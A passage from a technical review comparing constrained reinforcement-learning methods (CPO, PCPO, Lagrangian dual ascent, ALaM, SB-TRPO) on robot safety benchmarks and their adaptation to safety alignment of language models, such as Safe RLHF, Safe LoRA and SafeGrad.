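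Dual ascent is even less stable with such a network, because changing the multiplier in one state also changes it in others. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and outputs a multiplier of $w$ in a dangerous state and $2w$ in a safe one. If the excess is 1 in the dangerous state and 0 in the safe one, a gradient step of size 1 raises the dangerous state's multiplier by 1 and the safe state's by 2, which leaves the safe state with the larger multiplier.

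ALaM instead calculates the value that each multiplier should have,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\big),$$

and trains the network to match these targets by least squares. $F(s)$ is the discounted number of unsafe steps that the policy will take from $s$, and its limit is zero. In the toy network with $\rho = 1$, the best fit raises the two multipliers by 0.2 and 0.4. The safe state still gets too much, since one weight can't represent the right answer, but the error is much smaller because the fit counts the unwanted change as well as the wanted one.

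The algorithm also adds the quadratic penalty. Whenever the overall violation exceeds $1/\rho$, it multiplies the penalty's strength, $\rho$, by a fixed factor, up to a maximum. It updates the multiplier network less often than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond.

A count of unsafe steps can't be negative, so with accurate estimates the target for the multiplier is never below its current value. The penalty in a state can therefore rise, but it can't fall after the policy has become safe there. This suits a requirement of zero violations, but it makes an early overestimate of danger hard to undo.

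Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof requires reward to be concave and $F$ convex in the policy. They acknowledge that this assumption is necessary, but neural-network policies don't generally satisfy it. The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, which can be false when no policy is strictly inside the safety limit. In their experiments, a version built on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, was safer and had higher return than the baselines, and its multipliers indicated which states were risky.

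## How the methods compare in experiments

Published comparisons contradict one another. CPO stayed within its cost limit better than dual ascent in a 2017 comparison, but did much worse than two Lagrangian methods in 2019. PCPO violated the limit far less than CPO in 2020, but incurred more cost than CPO in all seven tasks of a 2025 comparison. The studies differ in their tasks, cost limits, batch sizes and tuning, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

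A policy that ignores the limit can usually get a higher return, so a return means little without the policy's cost. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, and compare returns only among the former. This rule is sensible for safety, but it also ranks a robot that learns to stand still highly, which happens in some of the experiments below.

### CPO against dual ascent, 2017

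Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, an ant and a humanoid on the Circle task, and the point mass and the ant on Gather, where each apple gives a reward of 10 and each bomb counts 1 toward the safety limit. They ran each task five times with the point mass and ten times with each of the other robots. The limits ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather (about one bomb every ten episodes) to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. They mainly compared CPO with a version of TRPO that used dual ascent and had the same trust region, line search and safety margin as CPO.

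CPO approximately enforced the limit in every task, and with the point mass its cost followed the limit almost exactly. Dual ascent usually met the limit by the end of training but corrected too much or too little before then. CPO generally had fewer violations without lowering return.

The clearest failure of dual ascent was a spike in cost in Ant-Circle. For about 350 updates the ant could not run, so its cost stayed near or below the limit, which did little to raise the multiplier. When the ant learned to run, the cost rose sharply. The learning rate was 0.01, so a cost 10 above the limit raises the multiplier by 0.1 per update. Starting from zero, the multiplier would need ten updates to reach 1, which was too low for this task in the runs with fixed penalties. Each update used about 200 episodes, so the penalty would still be too weak after about 2,000 episodes over the limit. CPO computes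 its multiplier from the latest batch, so it can respond at the next update.

An obvious remedy is to start with a high multiplier and let it fall. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1000 in the point-mass tasks. The policies met the limit, but their return could be much lower. Such a high starting value is a very unfavourable test of the idea because the multiplier falls so slowly. Cost can't be negative, so the slack can't exceed the limit, which was 5 in Circle. The multiplier can therefore fall by at most 0.05 per update, and needs at least 20,000 updates, or a billion time steps, to reach zero. In Gather, with a limit of 0.1, it needs at least a million updates. The experiment is therefore little guide to how a starting value of 5 or 10 would perform.

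Achiam and colleagues' argument against moderate starting values is stronger. The multiplier falls while the policy is safe. If the agent later learns a new skill, as the ant did, the penalty weight needed to keep it safe can rise faster than dual ascent can raise the multiplier.

The multiplier's learning rate probably also hurt dual ascent's results. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01, found that 0.01 worked better, and used it for every task, although the constraint limits differed by a factor of 100. In Gather, a point mass that hits bombs at three times the permitted rate exceeds the limit by 0.2, which raises the multiplier by 0.002 per update. After 100 such updates, the penalty for hitting a bomb is 0.2, while the reward for an apple is 10. Dual ascent would have been a stronger baseline with a separate learning rate for each task, or with the constraints scaled to a common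 size.

### Safety Gym, 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and tested CPO again on it. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while staying out of marked hazard areas and avoiding fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons, depending on the task. Three robots (a point, a car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two obstacle densities make 18 environments. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent can't memorise one safe route as it could in Circle.

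Each step with an unsafe contact counted as 1 toward a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm three times in each environment, for 54 runs per algorithm. They trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

Each result is divided by that of PPO without constraints. A violation is a method's cost above the limit divided by PPO's cost above the limit. If the limit is 25 and PPO's cost is 125, PPO is 100 above the limit, so a violation of 0.59 means a cost of 84 and a violation of 0.02 means a cost of 27.

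| Environments | Return: CPO | TRPO with dual ascent | Violation: CPO | TRPO with dual ascent | Cost rate in training: CPO | TRPO with dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Point | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Car | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Doggo | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

CPO failed to fully satisfy the limit in nearly all environments. With dual ascent, TRPO and PPO both met it more or less reliably, and PPO's figures over all 18 environments were 0.24, 0.03 and 0.25. Ray and colleagues call CPO's poor performance surprising and say it contradicts the 2017 result. They attribute it to approximation errors in CPO and infer that these environments are harder than those CPO was tested on before.

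The cost rate is the strongest evidence against CPO. Its main advantage was supposed to be safety during training, but it incurred more than twice as much cost over the whole of training as the Lagrangian version of the same optimiser. CPO also did poorly on safety in the later navigation experiment by Eckel and colleagues, where it averaged a cost of 42.6 against a limit of 25.

With Doggo, however, dual ascent met the limit but accomplished almost nothing. It earned 5% of PPO's return when built on TRPO and no return when built on PPO. Ray and colleagues note that unconstrained methods learned to walk, but none of the constrained methods learned to walk safely. CPO's excess cost with Doggo was slightly larger than PPO's, but about 30% below that of unconstrained TRPO, which is the fairer comparison because CPO builds on TRPO.

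The table can't show which method earns more at the same cost, because the two never reached the same cost.

### PCPO against CPO, 2020

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the same six tasks used to compare the two projections. They kept the 2017 limits in Circle and Gather and set a limit of zero in the Grid and Bottleneck traffic tasks. They ran each method five times per task, with the same $\delta$ of 0.0001. They report that PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward than earlier methods.

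The difference between PCPO and CPO varied widely by task. PCPO had 6.7 times less constraint violation in Grid (an 85% reduction), 5.4 times less in Bottleneck, 66 times less in Circle and 15 times less in Gather. The ratios for Circle and Gather, the point-mass tasks, compare the cost each method had accumulated by the time it reached the same reward. Such a ratio depends on the reward level chosen and can become very large if one method has accumulated almost no cost. It is relevant to safety during training, but a factor of 66 doesn't mean that the final policies differed by nearly that much.

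Yang and colleagues also write that only PCPO learned policies that satisfied the constraint in every task. This can't be true of PCPO with the KL projection in the Grid task, where it did worse on the constraint than TRPO.

The paper offers much less evidence about Lagrangian methods. Yang and colleagues show results for dual ascent and a fixed penalty only in the two point-mass tasks, omitting them from the other four for clarity. In Circle, the cost under dual ascent fluctuated, and they judged the method too conservative about reward. The fixed penalty earned slightly more reward and came close to meeting the limit, but finding a good weight took a lot of work.

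The exact baseline they ran is also unclear. The printed formula for dual ascent adds the weighted cost to the reward instead of subtracting it, and omits the cut-off that keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. These are probably misprints. But the list of settings also leaves out the multiplier's learning rate, which mattered so much in 2017, so readers can't reproduce the comparison.

The comparison with CPO is more solid, since both methods used the same networks, batches and trust region. But the trust region suited PCPO, because $\delta$ was much smaller than the value *Constrained Policy Optimization* used, and a small $\delta$ slows CPO's recovery but not PCPO's. CPO also ran without the safety margin that the original paper added to the cost.

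This may also explain the extra reward. From a feasible policy, CPO's step gains at least as much surrogate reward as a KL projection with the same $\delta$, so PCPO shouldn't earn more reward. But PCPO could earn more if CPO spent many updates in recovery, where it ignores reward. Yang and colleagues ran CPO with $\delta = 0.01$ in a separate test of its line search, but they didn't compare it with PCPO at that setting.

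### A comparison with a cost limit of zero, 2025

Safety Gymnasium is a maintained and extended version of Safety Gym. It comes with SafePO, a library that implements many constrained algorithms in the same framework, so newer papers can compare against more methods than the early studies did. *SB-TRPO* uses SafePO to run ten existing methods, including PCPO, CPO, C-TRPO and several Lagrangian ones. Its own algorithm requires each update to achieve a fixed share, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the rest of the step to increase reward.

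The cost limit was zero. Each method had five runs of 20 million steps in each of seven tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table lists the average return and then the average cost over the last 50 episodes.

| Return / cost | Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 12 / 4.4 | −1.4 / 14 | −0.58 / 17 | −1.6 / 18 | −0.95 / 17 | 750 / 3.9 | −8.2 / 73 |
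| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −0.89 / 13 | 880 / 0 | −3.8 / 0.02 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 / 3.9 | −1.7 / 7.8 | −1.3 / 8.9 | −2.5 / 8.7 | −2.1 / 8.5 | 4.2 / 0.00 | −18 / 0.06 |
| TRPO with dual ascent | 13 / 18 | −0.65 / 9.3 | −0.21 / 6.3 | 0.11 / 17 | 0.29 / 16 | 160 / 2.1 | 21 / 6.3 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 8.7 / 22 | −0.47 / 27 | −0.20 / 34 | 2.8 / 42 | 2.6 / 54 | 890 / 2.9 | 40 / 6.5 |
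| PPO with PID control | 1.3 / 27 | −3.4 / 13 | −0.99 / 34 | −2.3 / 17 | −0.79 / 23 | 1,000 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.04 |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 8.0 | 0.53 / 14 | 2.4 / 18 | 2.1 / 18 | 860 / 0.00 | 49 / 0.87 |

PCPO in this table is the projection method. A 2025 method based on preemptive penalties has the same abbreviation, so PCPO in other recent tables may refer to either one.

PCPO performed poorly. CPO had a lower cost than PCPO in all seven tasks, and TRPO with dual ascent had both a higher return and a lower cost than PCPO in five. In Hopper, PCPO had a higher return than dual ascent but also a higher cost. In Car Circle, PCPO's return was almost as high as that of dual ascent, at a quarter of the cost. That result is uncertain because the standard deviation of the cost was about twice the mean for both methods (8.5 for PCPO and 33 for dual ascent). PCPO also did well in the Circle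 tasks of 2020, so projection may suit a single fixed boundary better than scattered obstacles.

Ray and colleagues found that CPO had a higher return and a higher cost than dual ascent in Safety Gym. Here the relation is almost reversed, as CPO had a lower cost than TRPO with dual ascent in all seven tasks and a lower return in six. Much of this safety is worthless, because the robot earns reward in the Goal tasks for approaching its target, and a negative return suggests that it tends to move away.

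No method came close to zero cost in the Push and Goal tasks, and the averages understate how bad the unsafe episodes were. In Point Goal, 86% of CPO's episodes had no violation, so its average cost of 9.3 means the remaining episodes averaged about 66.

*SB-TRPO* explains CPO's low returns with a small example. An agent in the first state can enter a second state or stay out of it. In the second state, one action earns reward safely and another risks a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes takes the risky one, so its expected cost is above the limit of zero and CPO goes into recovery. Entering the second state raises the expected cost because the agent may still take the risky action there, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. CPO reduces the probability of the risky action, but the trust region keeps that probability above zero,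 so recovery never ends. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of entering, it can never earn more than half of the best possible return.

The example assumes exact calculations, but measurements from training agree with it. In Car Circle, most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed against it, as expected of recovery steps. Most SB-TRPO updates were at 60° to 70° to the reward gradient, so they raised reward as well.

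A zero limit is even less suitable for C-TRPO. Its barrier needs a policy's cost to be below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero, so by its definition C-TRPO only minimises cost. This is consistent with its return of 4.2 in Hopper, where CPO reached 880. The table therefore can't be used to judge how well the barrier works.

With a cost limit of zero, dual ascent has the same problem as ALaM, because its multiplier can rise but never fall. A low starting value or learning rate for the multiplier leaves the policy unsafe for a long time, and a high one makes it permanently too cautious. In the Goal tasks, dual ascent had two to three times the cost and a much higher return with PPO as the underlying optimiser than with TRPO.

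*SB-TRPO* also reports tests of the existing methods with a looser limit of 15. In the speed-limited tasks and Car Circle, the looser limit made them much less safe but barely raised their returns. In the harder tasks, it raised their returns modestly and again made them clearly less safe.

### Why the rankings change

The cost limit is the most convincing explanation for CPO's two different results, because it determines how often CPO's updates take reward into account. In the two-parameter example, CPO can remove an excess of 0.05 and still gain 0.08 in surrogate reward. If the designer lowers the limit by 0.3, the same policy has an excess of 0.35, which is more than one step can remove. CPO then takes a recovery step and loses 0.47 in surrogate reward. A policy slightly over a limit of 25 is therefore likely to get back within the limit while still gaining reward, but the same policy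 under a limit of zero is likely to need a recovery step.

Noise makes the difference larger. Suppose that a policy's true cost is 28 and that the average over a batch has a standard error of 3.7, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes. If the limit is 25, the average falls below it in about a fifth of the batches, and CPO then pursues reward even though the policy violates the constraint. This can't happen with a limit of zero, because the measured cost is never negative. At most, the policy appears to be exactly at the limit, after a batch with no violations.

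The amount of data per update also fits the pattern in the robot tasks. The 2017 and 2020 studies used up to 1,000 episodes per update for the point mass in Circle and 200 for the ant, whereas Safety Gym used 30, or 60 for Doggo. In the example above, using 1,000 episodes instead of 30 would reduce the standard error from 3.7 to 0.6. Such errors affect CPO more than dual ascent because CPO recomputes its multiplier from each batch. In the two-parameter example, $b$ is −0.1 and CPO's multiplier is 1.33. If the estimate of $b$ is off by 0.1 in either direction, the multiplier becomes 1.09 or 1.50. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same error changes dual ascent's multiplier by only 0.001.

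Noise may not be the complete explanation, because PCPO still met the limit quickly when Yang and colleagues used only ten Circle episodes per update. But Circle has the same layout in every episode, whereas in Safety Gym the positions of all the obstacles change between episodes. The number of episodes an algorithm needs depends on how much they vary.

Step size matters most to whether PCPO or CPO does better. Small steps slow CPO's recovery, as in the 2020 experiments. PCPO has trouble when the policy's cost is far over the limit, because its correction can leave the trust region. Suppose the largest step the trust region allows would lower the predicted cost by 1, and the policy is 18 over its limit, like PCPO's final policies in Point Goal. Removing all of the excess at once takes a correction 18 times as long as that step, with 324 times the permitted KL divergence. Unless the implementation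 shortens the correction, the linear prediction of cost is likely to be useless over that distance.

PCPO violated the constraint less than CPO in the traffic tasks, where the limit was also zero, so a zero limit alone can't be what hurts it. Small batches can't be the whole explanation either, because Yang and colleagues used only about 25 episodes per update in Grid and 50 in Bottleneck. Step size remains a possible cause, since they used a small $\delta$ in those tasks. Separating these causes would require running both methods on the same tasks with several values of $\delta$ and several batch sizes.

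Network size is a weaker candidate explanation. The networks used for the robot tasks in 2017 and 2020 have about 2,000 weights connecting their two hidden layers, and those in Safety Gym have about 65,000. A larger network makes the cost gradient noisier and $H^{-1}a$ harder to approximate. CPO and PCPO use both quantities to set the strength of the correction, whereas dual ascent uses only the measured cost. The larger networks could therefore have contributed to CPO's failure in Safety Gym. But PCPO did badly in 2025 with networks not much larger than those it had succeeded with in 2020, and none of these studies varied network size on its own.

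Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor that had made CPO's constraint stricter in 2017, but this probably explains less of CPO's excess over the limit. CPO came close to the limit without the predictor in the 2017 tasks, so leaving it out is unlikely, on its own, to produce an excess more than half as large as that of an algorithm that ignores cost.

Tuning is harder to judge, because the methods got unequal attention in every paper. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for dual ascent. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results don't show the best any algorithm can do. *SB-TRPO* uses SafePO's default settings for the existing methods, which may not suit a limit of zero, since Safety Gymnasium's usual limit is 25. It stresses how sensitive dual ascent is to its starting value under a zero limit, but its main comparison includes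 only one configuration of each method. For its own algorithm, it tests a range of safety settings and two ways of estimating advantages. The chosen safety setting is the same in all seven tasks, though, and the paper reports that results change gradually around it.

In all three papers that introduce an algorithm, the new algorithm performs best. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers understand their own method best, notice when it works badly, and choose tasks that show the problem it solves. *SB-TRPO*, for example, is about zero-cost constraints, under which a recovery phase does the most harm, and its main table includes only those constraints.

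Safety Gym is the exception because Ray and colleagues weren't proposing a new algorithm, and Joshua Achiam, first author of the CPO paper, co-wrote it. The benchmark also has the most runs and reports a figure for cost during training. Its finding that dual ascent keeps to a cost limit of 25 better than CPO is therefore the most credible result in this group, at least for noisy navigation tasks with about 30 episodes per update. The benchmark doesn't include PCPO.

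The evidence on PCPO is weaker for safety during training than for the final policies. *SB-TRPO* assumes that agents learn in simulation and treats safety during training as outside its scope, so its table covers only the final policies. Of these studies, only the one from 2020 compares PCPO with a Lagrangian method on violations during training, and it used five runs in each of two point-mass tasks.

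## Applying the two methods to language models

A developer who trains a language model to be helpful without being harmful must also choose between projection and a penalty. But the policy has billions of parameters instead of thousands, and no simulator can measure the harm it does.

The policy is the language model itself. Given a prompt $x$, it writes a response $y$ one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward model $R(x,y)$ scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model $C(x,y)$ scores how harmful it is. Both are usually neural networks that developers train on human judgements. Training also penalises the policy for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the problem is

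$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \tau\, \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le h,$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on drift and $h$ is the cost limit.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to people's overall preferences. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Annotators first judged whether each response was safe, meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave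 a single overall preference.

The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cost limit is meaningless without such an anchor.

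Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \beta\lambda b,$$

where $b$ is a moving average of the excess cost and $\beta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. This is dual ascent on the logarithm of $\lambda$. It keeps the multiplier positive, but it makes a small multiplier slow to react. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, a multiplier of 10 jumps to 27 in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.101. Ordinary dual ascent would add 0.1 in both cases. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore spend many updates over the limit after it learns something harmful, like the ant that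 learned to run.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and went through three rounds of labelling, fitting the reward and cost models, and reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful responses from the current model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. Crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also had a higher helpfulness rating, and the difference implies that human judges would prefer it to Alpaca-7B on helpfulness about 89% of the time.

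Each round brought new data as well as more training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one objective for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF. The test included no weights between 2 and 5, so a good fixed weight may exist in that range.

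A cost limit can also make a safe model less safe. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran Safe RLHF as a baseline on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests. Attacks then succeeded more often on all seven of their safety benchmarks, rising from 7.5% to 41% on one of them. They were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the baseline well. But one would also expect this result if the model started below the cost limit, because training can then increase reward by letting the cost rise toward the limit.

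### Finding the multiplier without oscillation

The KL term removes one difficulty of the penalty method. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the best policy jumped from one extreme to the other as $\lambda$ passed 1. With the KL term, the best policy for a given multiplier is unique and changes smoothly:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\tau}\right).$$

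Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer, with reward 1 and cost 1, or to refuse, with reward 0 and cost 0. With $\tau = 1$ and a limit of 0.2, the right multiplier is $1 + \ln 4 \approx 2.39$, and the best policy gives the harmful answer 20% of the time.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this structure to find the multiplier before training the model. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ into the Lagrangian leaves a convex function of $\lambda$ alone,

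$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\tau}\right)\right] + \lambda h,$$

which a program can estimate from the starting model's responses and then minimise. After that, a single training run with a fixed penalty is enough. However, a network may not reach the ideal policy, and a multiplier chosen in advance can't correct the difference. Methods that keep adjusting the multiplier can, but they may oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) accordingly aims for a proof that the last policy converges.

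### When the multiplier has no effect

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a network to predict future reward. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division distorts a Lagrangian penalty.

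In the simplest case, the reward on a harmful prompt is $1 - C$, where $C$ is the harm, so the penalised reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)C$. One harmless response ($C = 0$) and one harmful one ($C = 1$) then have penalised rewards of 1 and 0 when $\lambda = 0$, and 1 and −9 when $\lambda = 9$. GRPO normalises both pairs to $+1$ and $-1$, so raising the multiplier changes nothing. When reward and cost measure different things, the multiplier has some effect, but changing it also alters the relative weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and cost separately and then apply the multipliers, which made the limits more effective in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

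Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found the same cancellation when training a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The multiplier for harm rose above 3, but the trained models gave harmful help on 10.2% of adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for models without any limit.

Han's models had to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. An off-the-shelf model estimated both rates. It ranked responses well but overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. Dual ascent stops raising a multiplier only when the estimated rate falls to 10%, which would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, even though it refused only about 2% of benign requests. Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled responses.

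| Three runs each | Harmful help on adversarial prompts | Refusals of benign requests | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – |
| Limits, uncorrected estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.42 |
| Limits, corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0 |

Both runs with limits in the table normalise reward and cost separately, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the correction. The labels came from the same AI judge that measured the results, which could make the method look better than it is. But in a related set of runs, labels from a different judge gave nearly the same harm rate, 6.6% instead of 6.1%. The limit applies only to the training prompts. On HADES, a benchmark of attacks that the model had not seen in training, harmful help fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above 10%.

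### Projecting away from unsafe directions

Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can undo its safety training. Most work that applies projection to language models addresses this problem by removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety, and it doesn't use a cost limit.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) applies projection to the weights. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction for each layer. Safe LoRA compares each correction with an "alignment matrix", the difference between the safety-trained model's weights and those of the base version without that training. It projects corrections that deviate too far onto the subspace defined by that matrix. This needs no data, but it does need a threshold for how much deviation to allow. *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to tune the similarity threshold between 0.1 and 1. Another weakness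 is that a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so a correction that exactly reversed the safety training would also lie inside the subspace.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, project the gradient at every step. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the loss on the user's task and $g_s$ the gradient of a safety loss, which measures how far the model has moved from the original model's answers to harmful prompts. If $g_u^T g_s$ is negative, learning the task would raise the safety loss, and the method replaces $g_u$ with

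$$g_u - \frac{g_u^T g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

This projection has the same form as PCPO's L2 projection when the excess cost is zero. To first order, a small enough step along the projected gradient won't raise the safety loss, but this doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. Like the projection in LPPG-RL, this one neither reduces existing harm nor lets the model use any slack in the safety constraint.

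Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a user's training data. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 3.3% to 4.2% with their method, and from 3.1% to 37.5% with a simpler defence that adds safety examples to the training data. Accuracy on the user's task was about half a percentage point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The projection may explain only part of this. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the two gradients was −0.05, so the projection removed a component only a twentieth as long as the task gradient. The method then adds the safety gradient to the update, which actively restores safe behaviour. Yi and colleagues also trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately and can therefore undo the projection. If $g_s = (1, 1)$ and the projected task gradient is $(1, -1)$, a plain gradient step leaves the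 safety loss unchanged. But if AdamW halves the step in the first parameter, the parameters move in the direction $(-0.5, 1)$, which raises the safety loss.

It's also unclear how often harmless data cause a conflict. Yi and colleagues found almost none (a cosine of 0.02), but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the gradients for mathematics and code mostly opposed the safety gradient. The choice of task could explain the difference, since Yi and colleagues used sentiment classification by default.

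Niu and colleagues reverse the roles, using projection to protect a model's general abilities from safety training. They record the inputs $K$ that each layer receives on general tasks and project the safety gradient so that the change in weights, $\Delta$, satisfies $\Delta K = 0$. The layer's output on those inputs then stays the same, since $(W + \Delta)K = WK$. In practice they ignore directions in which the inputs vary very little, so the equality is approximate. They prove that the projected gradient still improves the safety objective for a suitable step size, but the method does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

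### Projecting onto a measured limit

*SPARD* (2026) comes closer to PCPO because its projection uses a limit. After an ordinary fine-tuning step to $\theta^+$, it measures the safety loss $L_s$ on a set of safety examples. If the loss is above the limit $h$, the method moves the parameters to

$$\theta^+ - \frac{L_s(\theta^+) - h}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

PCPO uses data gathered before the reward step to predict the constraint cost after it. SPARD can measure its loss after the step, because scoring fixed examples doesn't require sampling from the new policy. This removes one source of error, although the correction still uses a linear approximation. However, SPARD limits only the loss on chosen examples, and a model can imitate those well and still write something harmful in response to a new prompt.

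*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the share of safety examples on which the loss rises by more than a set amount. This share has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth upper bound on it. If a fine-tuning update would raise the bound too quickly, the method projects the update onto the half-space of acceptable directions. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, but it estimates the bound from small batches, and the noise in these estimates can lead to violations of the limit. A buffer reduces these violations but doesn't rule them out.

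Both methods use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given responses. No published study appears to have trained a language model as PCPO trains a robot, by alternating reward steps with projections onto a limit on the expected cost of the model's own responses. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses a CPO-style update, but leaves the language models unchanged and trains only a separate network with three layers of 64 units. That network decides whether to accept an answer from a cheap language model, accept one from an expensive model, or try again.

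An older method projects a language model's output distribution. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) looks for the distribution closest to a pretrained model, in KL divergence, that meets targets such as "half of the texts mention a female character". It has no reward, but adding one gives a neat result. Let $\pi_R$ be the best policy without a cost limit, which is $\pi_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 0$. Then

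$$\tau\,\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_R) = \tau\,\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \text{constant}.$$

The policy closest to $\pi_R$ that respects the cost limit is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. If a developer could optimise the reward fully and then project exactly, the projection would lose no reward, unlike in PCPO, and would give the same policy as the right multiplier. In practice, developers can do neither step exactly, and they still have to find the multiplier to compute the projection.

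### The cost of projection at scale

Niu and colleagues call constrained reinforcement learning methods computationally prohibitive for language models. That is true of the Fisher matrix itself, which has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion parameters. Even the Fisher matrix for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

The conjugate gradient method avoids storing the matrix, but it keeps about four vectors of seven billion numbers, each of which takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Each iteration also needs extra passes through the model, and ten iterations may not be enough, since they were too few for a far smaller network on the Grid task.

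Approximations can reduce the memory and computation needed. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) considers Kronecker products, which would replace the matrix for the layer described above with two matrices of 17 million entries each. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) models curvature in only part of the parameter space. A developer could also train only LoRA corrections. At rank 8, the same layer has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 17 million, so the vectors are 256 times shorter.

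*TROLL* (2025) avoids the Fisher matrix by projecting the model's next-token probabilities onto a KL trust region, which requires a search over one number. It has no cost limit, and adding one would be harder because a limit on average cost depends on the probabilities for all prompts together.

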